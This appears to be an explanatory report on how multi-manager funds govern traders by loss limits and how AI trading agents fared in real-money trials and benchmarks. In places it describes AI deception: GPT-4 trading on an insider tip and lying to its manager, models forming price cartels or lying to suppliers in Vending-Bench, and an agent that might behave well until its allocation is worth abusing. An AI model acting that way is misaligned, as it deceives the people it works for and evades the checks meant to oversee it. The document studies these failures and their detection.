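### Looking skilled by selling insurance

A manager with no skill can also avoid hitting the thresholds for years by taking a risk that rarely causes a loss. Dean Foster and Peyton Young described the method in *The Hedge Fund Game* (2008). The manager sells options, which work like insurance against an unlikely event, and reports the premiums from buyers as profit. If the event doesn't happen, the manager's results can exactly match a skilled trader's, even if the manager doesn't know how the skilled trader makes money. If it does happen, the losses are enormous.

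Suppose the event has a 10% chance of happening each year and the options sell at a fair price, so the manager makes nothing on average. If the book gains 5% in years without the event, it must lose 45% when the event happens, because 0.9 × 5% = 0.1 × 45%.

The imitator has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of going five years without the loss. On the earlier assumptions, only 55% of managers with a Sharpe ratio of 1 would get through five years without a 7.5% drawdown if the firm never halved their books. Halving would help many more of them last that long, but the imitator would still look at least as reliable as most of them until the event happened. A drawdown stop wouldn't limit the loss, because the whole 45% comes at once.

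Staged allocation makes the imitation far more expensive. Suppose that the manager starts with $100m and the firm doubles the allocation after every clean year:

| Year | Allocated capital | Profit in a clean year | Loss if the event happens | Chance that it first happens this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100m | $5m | $45m | 10% |
| 2 | $200m | $10m | $90m | 9% |
| 3 | $400m | $20m | $180m | 8.1% |
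| 4 | $800m | $40m | $360m | 7.3% |
| 5 | $1.6bn | $80m | $720m | 6.6% |

A loss in year five falls on 16 times the first allocation. The firm loses $720m, after making $75m from the manager's four clean years. Starting small protects the firm only if the loss comes early. It would not protect the firm from a trader, or an AI agent, that deliberately behaved well until its allocation was large enough to be worth abusing.

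If the manager receives 20% of each clean year's profit and never has to pay anything back, their expected pay over the five years is about $20m, although their expected trading profit is zero. Without the doubling, their expected pay would be less than $4m.

Holding back bonuses does little to discourage this scheme. If the firm paid nothing until the end of year five, the manager would still have a 59% chance of collecting $31m, which is worth $18m on average. If the firm paid bonuses each year, it would have to fine the manager about $49m when the event happened to make the scheme unprofitable. Few traders could pay that much, and the threat would also put off skilled managers, who sometimes lose money through bad luck.

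Foster and Young proved in *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010) that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones based on returns alone. Postponing bonuses or reclaiming them after losses doesn't solve the problem, and they found that even outright penalties for poor performance leave substantial scope for gaming.

They make an exception if the investor can also see the manager's positions and strategy. Multi-manager funds have an advantage here because they hold the positions in their own accounts. A risk office can limit how many options a manager sells, or calculate what the book would lose if the insured event happened and cap that loss.

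Citadel's cap on the ratio of stress losses to ordinary volatility works this way. To show a yearly profit of $50m on the $1bn book, the imitation would need to risk a loss of $450m. If the rest of the book produced volatility of $50m, the possible loss would be nine times the volatility, and a cap of four would limit it to $200m.

Under the cap, the manager could show the same $50m only by insuring against an event with a 20% chance of happening each year. Imitation would still be possible, but only about a third of such managers would go five years without the event happening, and the eventual loss would be less than half as large.

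However, this works only if the stress test includes the right event. Some trades work like selling insurance, even though they don't involve options. For example, after one company agrees to buy another, a trader can buy the target's shares slightly below the agreed price. The trader usually makes a small profit when the deal closes but loses much more if it collapses. A limit on option selling wouldn't affect this trade, and a test based on past share prices could miss the danger if few recent deals had failed.

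The firm may also want managers to sell some insurance, since buyers often pay more than the fair price for protection. Instead of banning it completely, the risk office then has to judge whether the premium justifies the possible loss. That requires estimating how likely a rare event is, and a few quiet years provide little evidence of whether its yearly chance is 2% or 10%. Even at 10%, more than half of all five-year periods would pass without it.

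### Hiding the loss

Imitators report their results honestly, but traders who falsify theirs can escape the thresholds entirely for a time, because only losses the firm knows about can trigger a loss limit.

The classic case is Nick Leeson, who brought down Barings, one of Britain's oldest banks, in February 1995. He ran both trading and settlement at its Singapore futures business, so he controlled the records and could hide his losses in an error account, number 88888, while reporting large profits to London. His managers thought he was a star trader and sent hundreds of millions of pounds to Singapore to support his positions.

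Leeson also sold options that would make money if the Japanese share market stayed calm. When the market fell after the Kobe earthquake of January 1995, he made much larger bets on a recovery. His hidden losses were a little over £200m at the end of 1994. Barings discovered them about two months later, and they eventually reached £827m, more than the bank's capital. Leeson had hidden losses, sold options and gambled when he had little left to lose, and each of these made the others more dangerous.

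A multi-manager fund separates the jobs that Leeson combined. Its operations staff settle the trades, and its banks keep their own records of what the fund owns, so a portfolio manager would need an accomplice or a serious failure of controls to hide a whole account. Staff who don't answer to the portfolio manager can also value the positions each day, which is easy for shares of large companies because their prices are public.

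A bond that hasn't traded for a month is harder to value. The valuation staff may have to rely on a model, or on quotes from dealers who want the manager's business. Suppose a $1bn book is really down $60m but includes $300m of rarely traded bonds valued 5% too high. The reported loss is only $45m, or 4.5%, so the firm doesn't halve the book. A manager can therefore delay a cut with a modest error in one part of the portfolio, and it may be hard to prove that the error was deliberate.

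### Altering the models

A researcher at a quantitative firm can distort the results by changing its forecasting models, without touching a trade or a price. In September 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that Jian Wu, a former researcher at the New York firm Two Sigma, secretly changed at least 14 such models between November 2021 and August 2023 (*Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers*, 2025). Wu had created or helped create the models, which the firm used to decide what to buy and sell.

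According to the SEC, Wu told Two Sigma that the models produced unique forecasts, when his changes had made them effectively copy the forecasts of the firm's other models. He allegedly received millions of dollars in incentive pay as a result. The SEC says the changes led Two Sigma to trade in amounts and concentrations it hadn't intended, which cost some clients at least $165m. The firm repaid them.

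Prosecutors also charged Wu with securities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, but the allegations are unproven. Investment Executive's *Quant developer allegedly duped firm* reported that he was at large. In a December 2023 court filing quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025), Wu blamed any loss on Two Sigma's "abysmally weak controls" and poor investment decisions. He said researchers commonly changed their own models without approval.

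If the allegations are true, they show a weakness in judging each model or book separately. A copy of a good model also forecasts well, so the firm has no reason to cut it based on its own record. The harm appears only in the combined portfolio. If a firm gives two models equal weight because it believes their results are unrelated, but one is secretly a copy of the other, the portfolio's volatility is 41% higher than planned and the firm pays twice for the same idea.

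Two Sigma could have made such changes much harder by controlling who could alter a live model. But ThinkAdvisor reports that, according to the SEC, many employees had unrestricted access to a database of parameters for some of the models. Staff had warned about this, and the firm took four years to address it. In January 2025 Two Sigma agreed to pay $90m in civil penalties to settle the SEC's charges over these weaknesses and related failures.

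A firm can also compare each model's forecasts with those of the others, as a multi-manager fund compares its managers' positions. A sudden rise in similarity is a good reason to inspect the code, but it doesn't prove copying, because two researchers who study the same data can independently reach the same forecast. The comparison can also miss copying, since a careful copier could add enough noise to keep the similarity below the level that triggers an inspection.

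## What have AI agents done with real money and fixed loss limits?

AI agents have traded real money in several public trials, mostly in small accounts and for a few weeks at a time. The agents are language models, like those behind ChatGPT, connected to software that shows them prices and carries out their trades. A fund considering giving such agents capital would need to know whether they obey their limits and whether they make money, and good results on one are little evidence of the other. Most of the evidence comes from companies that operate the agents they studied or sell similar ones.

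### Thousands of agents with real cryptocurrency

The largest trial was DX Terminal Pro, which the company DX Research Group (DXRG) ran for 21 days in February and March 2026. Users put real ether, a cryptocurrency, into 3,505 accounts called vaults, and one agent traded each vault. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, who all work for DXRG, describe the set-up in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026).

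The agents could trade 12 new memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies with no business behind them and prices that depend on popularity. Every few minutes, software sent each agent the latest prices, its holdings and its owner's instructions, and the agent chose whether to buy, sell or do nothing. Owners could rewrite the instructions, pause the agent or withdraw uninvested ether, but they couldn't choose the trades.

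*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by the same team, reports that only 16.2% of the vaults finished with a profit and that the median vault returned about half of what it had started with. Yet owners withdrew 92% of all the ether they had deposited, so the large vaults must have lost much less than the typical one, or held a lot of ether that their agents never invested.

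Fees caused part of the losses. Agents paid 2.3% on each purchase and each sale, so a coin had to rise about 4.8% for them to break even. A human day trader would probably have struggled in this market too, and the result is weak evidence of how the same agents would do trading shares of large companies.

The agents also crowded into the same coins. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a coin called FEET within an hour. The agents couldn't communicate, but they were all copies of one model receiving the same prices, and each purchase made the coin look more popular to the next agent. Sales were bunched too, with at least ten vaults selling the same coin within ten minutes on 3,878 occasions.

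### The second fleet

DXRG's next system, the DXAP live alpha, let users create agents that trade perpetuals (futures contracts with no expiry date) on the exchange Hyperliquid. In the 69 days to 15 August 2026, about 100 agents were active at any one time. Most traded an imaginary $10,000 at live prices. Only six of the 19 users in the real-money group placed real trades, for between $14 and $2,000 each.

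The fleet had lost $217,000 by 26 July, mostly in simulated money. It would still have lost $148,000 without trading fees, so fees were not the main problem this time. Over four days in August, 41% of the agents' trades made money, compared with 50% for a sample of human traders on the same exchange. The agents would have done even worse in a real market, because the simulation let them trade any amount without moving the price and charged nothing for holding perpetual futures.

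Barton and colleagues looked for evidence of a directional edge, meaning an ability to predict which way prices will move, and found none in either system. They had a strong commercial incentive to find one, so this negative result is easier to believe than a profit would have been.

In the same study, the agents' performance rankings in one period and the next had a correlation of 0.018, which is practically zero. A fund that gave more capital to the early winners would have done no better than one that chose agents at random.

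However, this doesn't prove that the agents were equally skilled. Even if their true Sharpe ratios varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between two separate months of results would be only about 0.08. A month is too short to tell agents apart, just as it is for portfolio managers. The results also depend heavily on luck. When DXRG ran identical set-ups on schedules 15 minutes apart, one lost $88 while the other made $21.

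### Contests between models

Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1, gives different companies' models the same money and instructions. According to Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* (May 2026), eight leading models each received $10,000 in each of four contests and traded American technology shares for two weeks. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and together the models lost about a third of the money, or about $107,000.

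The models were told to trade defensively in one contest, were allowed high leverage in another, and could see how their rivals were doing in a third. The best result came from xAI's Grok 4.20 in that third contest. It made 158 trades, while Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418 under the same instructions.

Two weeks is far too short to measure skill, and the 32 results are not independent, since the models traded the same group of shares. But the results suggest that many of the models traded too often and took too much risk. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, says language models can't really make money without a lot of supporting software and data. Nof1 sells a system for building trading agents, so he has an interest in saying so.

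The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 such contests. In each contest, at least one model made money, but the median model made money in only two. A company could truthfully advertise the winner's profit from any of these contests, but the best result among several models is weak evidence of skill.

### Were the agents just unlucky?

Simulations can repeat the same market many times, though they can't replace trading with real money. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) ran six models through three periods of the American stock market: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026. Each agent started with an imaginary $100,000 and could buy shares in up to ten of 56 large companies. The benchmark tests a free software package that Wang built.

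Alpha is the return left after subtracting what came from exposure to the market as a whole (beta) and from common styles of investing, such as buying recent winners. None of Wang's 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. Wang also replaced each share the agents traded with a random one from the same industry on the same day, and the random choices did about as well.

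Luck made a large difference here too. Two runs of the same model in the same period, differing only in a random setting, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The gap between the best and worst models of 2026 was only 8.7 points.

A single year-long run can't rule out modest skill, because it can detect only an alpha of about 14% a year or more. The average over all the runs is more informative, and it makes a positive alpha unlikely. But the agents saw only public prices and news, so the results don't cover an agent with private research or better data.

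None of Wang's models was among the largest available, so stronger ones might do better. DXRG's second paper offers some evidence against this. Three models given the same 416 recorded situations made decisions of practically identical quality, even though one, Claude Fable 5, cost about 25 times as much to run as the cheapest. But the test covered only seven days of trading.

### Four agents that kept to their stops

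The most favourable evidence on loss limits comes from *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026). All four authors work for Hygentra, which sells trading agents to retail investors and brokers. They examined 2,627 trades that four of its agents closed between 12 February and 27 August 2026, mostly in cryptocurrencies. Only 483 of these, or 18%, were real orders, and the first was on 21 July.

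For every trade, the agent declared a stop, the price at which the position would be closed at a loss. Across all losing trades, 97.5% of gross losses fell within the declared stops and 2.5% fell outside them. For example, if an agent set a stop 1% below the purchase price and lost 1.2%, 1% counts as within the stop and 0.2% as outside it.

| Agent's strategy | Trades | Losses within stops | Average return per trade |
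|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal (bets that a price move will reverse) | 178 | 99.6% | +0.836% |
| Trend following | 593 | 99.1% | +0.062% |
| Breakout (buys or shorts when a price leaves its usual range) | 349 | 98.1% | +0.028% |
| Momentum | 1,507 | 95.7% | −0.043% |

All four agents kept most of their losses within the stops, but only one earned much. The momentum agent would have lost money even if all its stops had worked exactly as set. Even the gap between the best and worst agents could be due to chance, since it isn't statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.08).

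The 97.5% figure also mostly measures how well Hygentra's software worked. The model chose the stop, but a separate program monitored the price and closed the position. The agent therefore could not hold a losing trade in the hope of a recovery, which is what stops are meant to prevent.

Naja and colleagues report two tests of the agents' behaviour. In one, the agents didn't set wider stops after a loss than after a gain, which the researchers take as evidence that the agents didn't take more risk to win the money back. But risk also depends on position size, which is missing from about 89% of the records. An agent could have doubled its position after every loss without failing this test.

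The other test found that the agents didn't trade more often after losses, but the test is weak. It compares the share of trades that came after a loss with the share that lost money. When trades happen one after another, the two shares are almost bound to match, because one trade follows each loss whether the agent waits a minute or a week. The test still provides some evidence because the agents could hold several positions at once.

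### When the limits failed

The study documents two failures. The reversal agent was allowed no more than five positions at a time, but it reached seven and stayed above five for 28 days in February and March. Hygentra included this limit in the agent's prompt, the written instructions the model receives before each decision, but evidently didn't enforce it in software. The agent wasn't trading real money at that point.

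Hygentra's staff caused the second failure. They switched off the program that carried out the stops while moving the system to new infrastructure. It stayed off from 13 to 25 August, which was 13 of the 38 days on which the agents could place real orders. The paper doesn't report stop results separately for real orders, so nobody outside the company can tell how well the stops worked when money was at risk.

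The interruption may also have made the results look better than they were. When the program restarted, it recorded overdue stops at their declared prices, which understated the loss if the market had already moved past them. The breakout agent's small overall profit becomes a loss without the 30 trades closed during those days.

Even a perfect stop on every trade doesn't limit the loss on the whole account. The momentum agent's returns on its 1,507 trades add up to −65 percentage points. If each position had used a tenth of the account, the agent would have lost about 6.5%, enough to pass Millennium's 5% cut threshold without a single large loss. A drawdown stop would catch this, but Hygentra's records don't include position sizes, so it's impossible to calculate an account's drawdown and see how a stop would have worked.

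### Limits in software and limits in the prompt

DX Terminal Pro kept its most important limits outside the model. The agents could swap one coin for another, but they couldn't withdraw money, change their own settings or trade coins that weren't on the approved list. Software rejected any trade that exceeded the owner's maximum size. The arrangement is much like a portfolio manager's permission to trade in accounts that belong to the fund. However, the hard limits that Barton and colleagues list don't include a cap on total losses, so an agent could keep trading until its owner intervened or the vault was nearly empty.

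The owner's other preferences reached the agent only through the prompt, and a model can misread a limit written there. In DXRG's tests before the launch, agents treated the instruction to put "up to 33%" of their money into a coin as a target, and some traded repeatedly to get back to exactly a third. In one test, agents cited rules that didn't exist, such as "Rule A", in 57% of their decisions to sell. This fell to 3% after the researchers rewrote the prompt. The preferences mostly worked as intended in the live event, where agents on the highest activity setting traded six times as often as those on the lowest.

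More dangerously, the agents in DXRG's second fleet typically used 5x leverage whether the market was calm or nearly six times as volatile. The exchange liquidates, or closes, a leveraged position when losses have used up most of its collateral. Only 3.2% of the fleet's positions were liquidated, but they accounted for 74% of gross losses.

The researchers tried to fix this by having the model calculate how far the price could move before a liquidation. When the agents stated that distance, they still chose the same position sizes, and their positions were liquidated more often (5.8% of the time, against 1.2% when they didn't state it). The calculation probably didn't cause the extra liquidations, since agents may have been more likely to do it before a risky trade.

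When the researchers compared the agents' own exits with a fixed software rule that closed every position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain, the rule did better by an average of 0.39% per position. About 60% of the improvement came from avoiding liquidations. But none of the 16 exit rules the researchers tried made the fleet profitable. Kaminski and Lo's stopping premium explains both results. If a trader's positions lose money on average, closing them early helps, but it only brings the average result closer to zero.

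The software stops could fail too. During one 48-hour period, the system reached a quota on stop orders and didn't try again, which left 24 of 35 new positions without protection. Barton and colleagues therefore recommend opening a position and placing its stop in a single step, so that one can't happen without the other.

### Do agents follow rules better than they pick shares?

Wang concludes that they do. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna traded nine shares and index funds. Wang added one rule at a time to its prompt and compared the results with those of the same model without the rule, making six comparisons for each rule.

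| Rule in the prompt | Change in share of money in stocks | Change in worst drawdown | Change in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold 30% cash when the market looks risky | −30.3 points | −9.4 points | −5.6 points |
| Always hold 50% cash | −49.6 points | −18.4 points | +0.1 points |
| Sell any share that falls 8% below its purchase price | −10.4 points | −5.0 points | −4.9 points |

A negative number in the drawdown column means a smaller drawdown. The two cash rules reduced the money in stocks and the drawdown in all or nearly all comparisons. The stop-loss rule's effect on drawdown could be due to chance, and so could every rule's effect on return. No rule helped the model choose better stocks.

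This is good evidence that the model responds to rules, but it doesn't show that the model always obeyed them. The figures are averages, so an agent could reduce its holdings a lot and still break the rule on some days, as Hygentra's reversal agent did with its five-position limit. A fund would want to know how often the agent broke the rule and by how much.

A stop in the prompt also works only when someone asks the agent for a decision. Wang's agents decide once every five trading days. A share with daily volatility of 2% has volatility of about 4.5% over five days, so it could be down 12% before the agent has a chance to sell at 8%.

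In the 2020 crash, the agents avoided part of the fall but missed much of the recovery, which is the usual result of selling after losses. On average they had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak on 19 February, 14% at its low on 23 March and only 42% at the end of June, when most of the rebound was over. They had no drawdown stop in these runs, but they sold as if they had one.

### ContestTrade, a simulated platform fund

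All of these agents kept their starting capital, plus or minus their results. The closest published system to a multi-manager fund is ContestTrade, which moves capital between agents according to their predicted performance. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), who work for the AI companies StepFun and FinStep, describe it in *ContestTrade* and report a simulated test on Chinese shares. Nobody seems to have published a live test.

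The system has two teams of agents. The first reads news, company reports and prices, and writes short summaries. The second uses the summaries to recommend trades. Each agent on the second team has its own belief about what makes money, such as following momentum or reacting to company events, much as the portfolio managers at a fund have different strategies. The system then funds these agents in four steps:

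1. It scores each agent on its recent results, mainly its Sharpe ratio over the last few days. It waits until the market has shown how a trade turned out before counting it.
2. A panel of language models grades the agent's reasoning from 1 to 5 on its logic, its evidence, its awareness of risk and whether the trade follows from the evidence. The panel doesn't know which agent it is grading, and good grades alone can't rescue an agent that is losing money.
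3. A statistical model, trained only on earlier results, uses the recent scores to predict the agent's Sharpe ratio over the next five days.
4. The system gives nothing to agents with a negative prediction and divides the capital among the others in proportion to their predictions.

The last step is a simple formula, where uᵢ is the predicted Sharpe ratio of agent i:

agent i's share of the capital = max(0, uᵢ) / the sum of max(0, u) over all agents

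Here is how it would divide capital among four agents on two occasions, with invented predictions:

| Agent's belief | First prediction | Share of capital | Second prediction | Share of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 2.0 | 50% | −0.2 | 0% |
| Company events | 1.5 | 37.5% | 0.3 | 75% |
| Reversal | 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.1 | 25% |
| Company finances | −1.0 | 0% | −0.5 | 0% |

The momentum agent goes from half of the capital to none in one step, which is much harsher than Millennium's halving. But unlike a dismissed portfolio manager, it can keep recommending trades without any capital, and the system can keep scoring them and fund it again as soon as its prediction turns positive.

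The scheme also has no drawdown stop, either for a single agent or for the whole portfolio. The formula compares the agents with one another and allocates all of the capital, even in the second allocation, when all three agents that had capital have much worse prospects than before. Three-quarters of the capital goes to an agent with a predicted Sharpe ratio of only 0.3. An agent may choose to hold cash, but the formula doesn't require it to.

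### How good is the evidence for ContestTrade?

In the simulation, covering January to June 2025, ContestTrade returned 52.8% with a Sharpe ratio of 3.12, while the Chinese market rose 4.4%. When the researchers removed the competition for capital among the trading agents, the return fell to 32.8% and the Sharpe ratio to 1.78. If these numbers are right, allocating capital by recent results added 20 percentage points to the six-month return.

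There are good reasons to doubt these results. Zhao and colleagues ran each version once and give no margins of error. By the simple rule from earlier, a Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4, slightly more than the difference between the two versions. That difference is probably more reliable than this comparison suggests, because both versions traded in the same market. Zhao and colleagues say that stronger conclusions would require longer tests and repeated runs.

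The predictions behind the allocations were also weak, with a correlation of only 0.079 between the agents' predicted and later rankings. Many small, independent bets can turn a weak prediction into a good return, but six months of allocations among a few agents doesn't provide many such bets. DXRG found even less persistence among its own agents, although they were more alike than ContestTrade's.

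The simulation may also have made the agents look better than they were. ContestTrade chooses its portfolio after the market closes, using all the news published up to that moment, but the simulation measures returns from one close to the next. If a company reports good results an hour after the close and an agent buys the shares, the agent's simulated return may include a price rise that happened before anyone could trade at the old price.

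Wang measured the effect of this kind of error on a simple rule that bought American shares after good headlines and shorted them after bad ones. The rule appeared to earn 0.32% per trade when it traded on evening news at that day's closing price. It lost 0.07% per trade when it waited for the news and traded at the next morning's price.

ContestTrade's worst drawdown was 12.4%, well beyond the 7.5% at which Millennium reportedly closes a book. A 7.5% stop would have ended the simulation early. A portfolio that simply buys Chinese shares is much more volatile than a market-neutral book, so the drawdown doesn't mean the strategy was bad. But a fund would have to reduce the size of such a system's positions before applying its usual thresholds.

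### How much do funds and brokers delegate?

Large investment firms use language models widely but rarely let them trade alone. Bloomberg reports that firms from JPMorgan to Balyasny have them read news, draft memos or detect fraud, and keep a person involved when real money is at stake. Intelligent Alpha, a small firm whose fund is driven by language models, may be an exception. But its head, Doug Clinton, says the models have "personalities that you have to manage almost like a human analyst", which suggests people still supervise them closely.

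JPMorgan's strategists have also designed a much narrower agent, which only decides which of four economic conditions the market is in. A fixed rule then divides the money between shares, bonds and other assets. The agent can't invent a trade or change the size of one. It beat a standard mix of shares and bonds in a simulation of past markets, but the models may have drawn on training data about what happened in years such as 2008.

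Retail investors can already delegate more. The simplest tools from trading apps carry out instructions, such as buying Bitcoin within a set price range, and leave the strategy to the customer. Companies such as Nof1 and Hygentra offer agents that choose trades within the customer's limits. Hygentra says the money stays in the customer's account. Customers who use these agents have to do the work of a fund's risk office, including deciding when an agent has lost too much.

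Some cryptocurrency projects sell tokens linked to a trading agent, but investors may be unable to check whether AI makes the trades. Naja and colleagues cite an audit of projects with 925,323 token holders. The holders' combined gains reached more than $2.4bn before turning into a loss of $192m. The auditors couldn't confirm that AI had made the trades, because public records show what a wallet bought but not who or what decided to buy it.

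No fund appears to have publicly described giving an AI agent its own allocation of real capital with a drawdown stop. DX Terminal Pro's agents had real capital but no limit on total losses, Hygentra's had a stop on each trade but none on the account, and ContestTrade's competed for simulated capital. A fund might well be doing it privately. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, says no AI trading bot he follows has shown a lasting edge, but he expects anyone who finds such an edge to keep quiet about it for some time.

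## Which conditions of the scheme hold for an AI agent?

A multi-manager fund can govern people by their losses because certain things are usually true of portfolio managers and their books. The firm rarely has to think about these things, but an AI agent may lack them. Five matter most:

1. The record belongs to a lasting individual, so whoever earned it will also make the next trades.
2. The books are mostly independent of one another.
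3. Harmful conduct shows up as a loss.
4. Good behaviour with a little capital predicts good behaviour with a lot.
5. Losses are bounded, and the firm can take back whatever remains.

None of these conditions holds perfectly for people. Nick Leeson, for example, reported large profits while making the losses that bankrupted Barings. The fair comparison for an AI agent is therefore an ordinary trader under ordinary controls.

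### A record without a lasting owner

A portfolio manager's track record still applies at a new fund because the same person will make the decisions there. An AI agent consists of a model, a prompt, tools, a memory and the software that connects them, and its operator can change any of these overnight without changing the agent's name. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, argues that an unchanged identity is not enough reason to presume that an agent's authority survives such a change. The evidence for an agent can also become outdated when the agent itself hasn't changed, for example if the market becomes far more volatile than the one in which the firm tested it.

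Models change quickly. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run small businesses, published results for five of Anthropic's Claude models in under four months of 2026: Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Under the t-statistic rule, a model that is used for only a few months needs a very high Sharpe ratio to distinguish its results from luck.

| Time in service | Expected t-statistic at a Sharpe ratio of 1 | Sharpe ratio needed for an expected t-statistic of 2 |
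|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.5 | 4 |
| 6 months | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 1 year | 1 | 2 |
| 4 years | 2 | 1 |

A record of good conduct doesn't carry over reliably from one model to the next either. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games against other models, while its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had been Andon Labs' examples of models that earned well without misconduct, but GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers.

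Changes outside the model can matter as much as changes to it. In DXRG's second fleet, the agents saw a list of the three contracts whose prices had risen most. Barton and colleagues found that the agents picked the third-ranked contract 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which had a similar market position but wasn't on the list. Adding one line to the list would change what the agents bought without any change to a model or a prompt.

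Momentum agents on the highest trading-frequency setting held about 11% of the positions but accounted for 62% of the liquidations, while momentum agents on lower settings had no liquidations in 411 positions. The setting may not explain the whole difference, because the owners who chose it may have differed in other ways. But a fund that raised this setting could make an agent much riskier while still relying on its record from the lower setting.

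The best counterargument is that an agent can build a track record faster. It can do this by making more independent bets, though measuring the same bets more often adds no evidence. If the expected profit on each bet is 2% of the profit's standard deviation, it takes 10,000 independent bets to reach an expected t-statistic of 2. A trader who makes 2,500 a year needs four years, and an agent that makes 40,000 a year needs three months.

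The agents in DX Terminal Pro made about 300,000 transactions in 21 days, but they all traded the same 12 coins, often in the same direction. Their transactions therefore contain less information than the same number of independent ones would. If simultaneous bets have a pairwise correlation of 0.05, any number of them contains no more information than 20 independent bets. Trading quickly helps an agent that can find thousands of unrelated opportunities, but few markets offer that many.

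A firm can also rerun an agent from the same starting point, which is impossible with a person. Wang's otherwise identical runs differed from each other by an average of 5.2 percentage points, which implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. The average of 25 runs would have a standard error of under one point. The firm would then know quite precisely how the agent does in that market, but it would still have only one market history to judge from.

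Reruns are more useful for studying conduct. Andon Labs paid $104 in model fees for each simulated year of GPT-6 Sol running a vending machine, and $810 for GPT-6 Astra. At the lower price, 100 simulated years would cost about $10,400. If the agent told no lies in any of those years, the firm could be fairly confident that it would lie in fewer than 3% of such years. A fund could not learn this about a newly hired manager so quickly. However, the figure would apply only to that version of the agent in that simulation, and the agent might act differently if it believed the consequences were real.

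### Copies that err together

A fund with a hundred managers gets some independence among their decisions without having to arrange it, because the managers have different educations, habits and blind spots. A hundred copies of one model lack those differences. DX Terminal Pro's agents rushed into the same coin although nobody had told them to act together.

The vaults' holdings also grew more alike. Barton and colleagues compared each pair of vaults by dividing the number of coins both held by the number at least one held. If one vault holds coins A, B and C and another holds B, C and D, they share two of four coins, or 0.5. The average for all pairs rose from 0.30 to 0.47 during the 21 days.

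On one day in July, 86 of the 91 active agents in the second fleet ran on the same model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus. The fleet should have been more varied, because its users created their own agents and wrote their own strategies. About 78% of the positions the agents opened were bets on rising prices, compared with about 60% for human traders on the same exchange. Nearly half of the agents' positions were in the nine contracts that the software displayed at the time.

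A risk office that knows most of its agents bet on rising prices can short the market to offset them, as it might for its human managers. Errors that it doesn't know about are more dangerous. Before the launch, DXRG's agents treated "up to 33%" as a target, and that misreading would have affected every copy that received the same wording. One human portfolio manager might misread a limit in the same way, but it's very unlikely that all of a fund's managers would do so at once.

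The agents did disagree to some extent. About 93% of DX Terminal Pro's trades happened in five-minute periods that contained both purchases and sales, so different instructions and holdings produced different decisions. A fund could get more variety by using several companies' models and giving each agent different data. It is hard to say how much this would help, because those models learn from much of the same text and would read the same news. No one seems to have published estimates of the correlation between the profits of agents built on different models.

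Human managers also crowd into the same trades, as the losses of 2026 showed, but their books seem to have very low correlations in ordinary times. If the 100 books in the earlier example were run by copies of a model and had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, their combined Sharpe ratio would be 1.4 instead of 10. Agents could be that correlated even on a quiet day, because they would be responding to the same prompt and the same prices.

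This also complicates the drawdown stop. Suppose 100 copies of a model run separate books, and one book reaches a 7.5% drawdown because the model misreads a kind of company announcement. The fund can close only that book and leave the other 99 prone to the same mistake, or it can close all 100 and sell everything at once, which pushes prices down. A fund with human managers faces this choice mainly in a crisis, but a fund that relies on one model faces it whenever it finds a serious flaw in the model or the provider withdraws it.

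### When harm shows up as profit

A loss limit can detect harm only if the harm reduces the book's profit. *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (2023), by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn, describes the best-known experiment on this point. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, played a trader at an imaginary company. Its manager wrote that the company was doing badly and needed better results. A colleague then passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 had been told that management disapproved of insider trading.

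GPT-4 traded on the insider tip in roughly three-quarters of the runs, and in about nine out of ten of those it then gave its manager a false reason for the trade. Insider trading tends to make money, so a fund that judged the agent by its drawdown would have had no reason to stop it and a good reason to allocate it more capital.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) questions how much the experiment reveals about a model's intentions. The prompt supplied both the role and the pressure, and changing the instructions greatly changed how often the model made the trade. The lie was also not an independent decision, because the illegal trade was already in the text GPT-4 was continuing when it wrote to its manager, which made a cover story more likely.

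These are good reasons not to conclude that GPT-4 wanted to deceive anyone, but they matter less to a fund, which also gives its agent a role, a profit target and bad news about results. A regulator is unlikely to excuse an illegal trade because the fund's own prompt encouraged it.

Later experiments had AI agents run vending machines instead of trading. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs, which helped run it, had seven real vending machines with a little over $14,000 in total sales by the time of its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

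Most of the evidence since then comes from a simulation, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model receives $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. Its score is its final bank balance. In a second version, the Arena, several models compete at the same location. Andon Labs instructs the model to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance.

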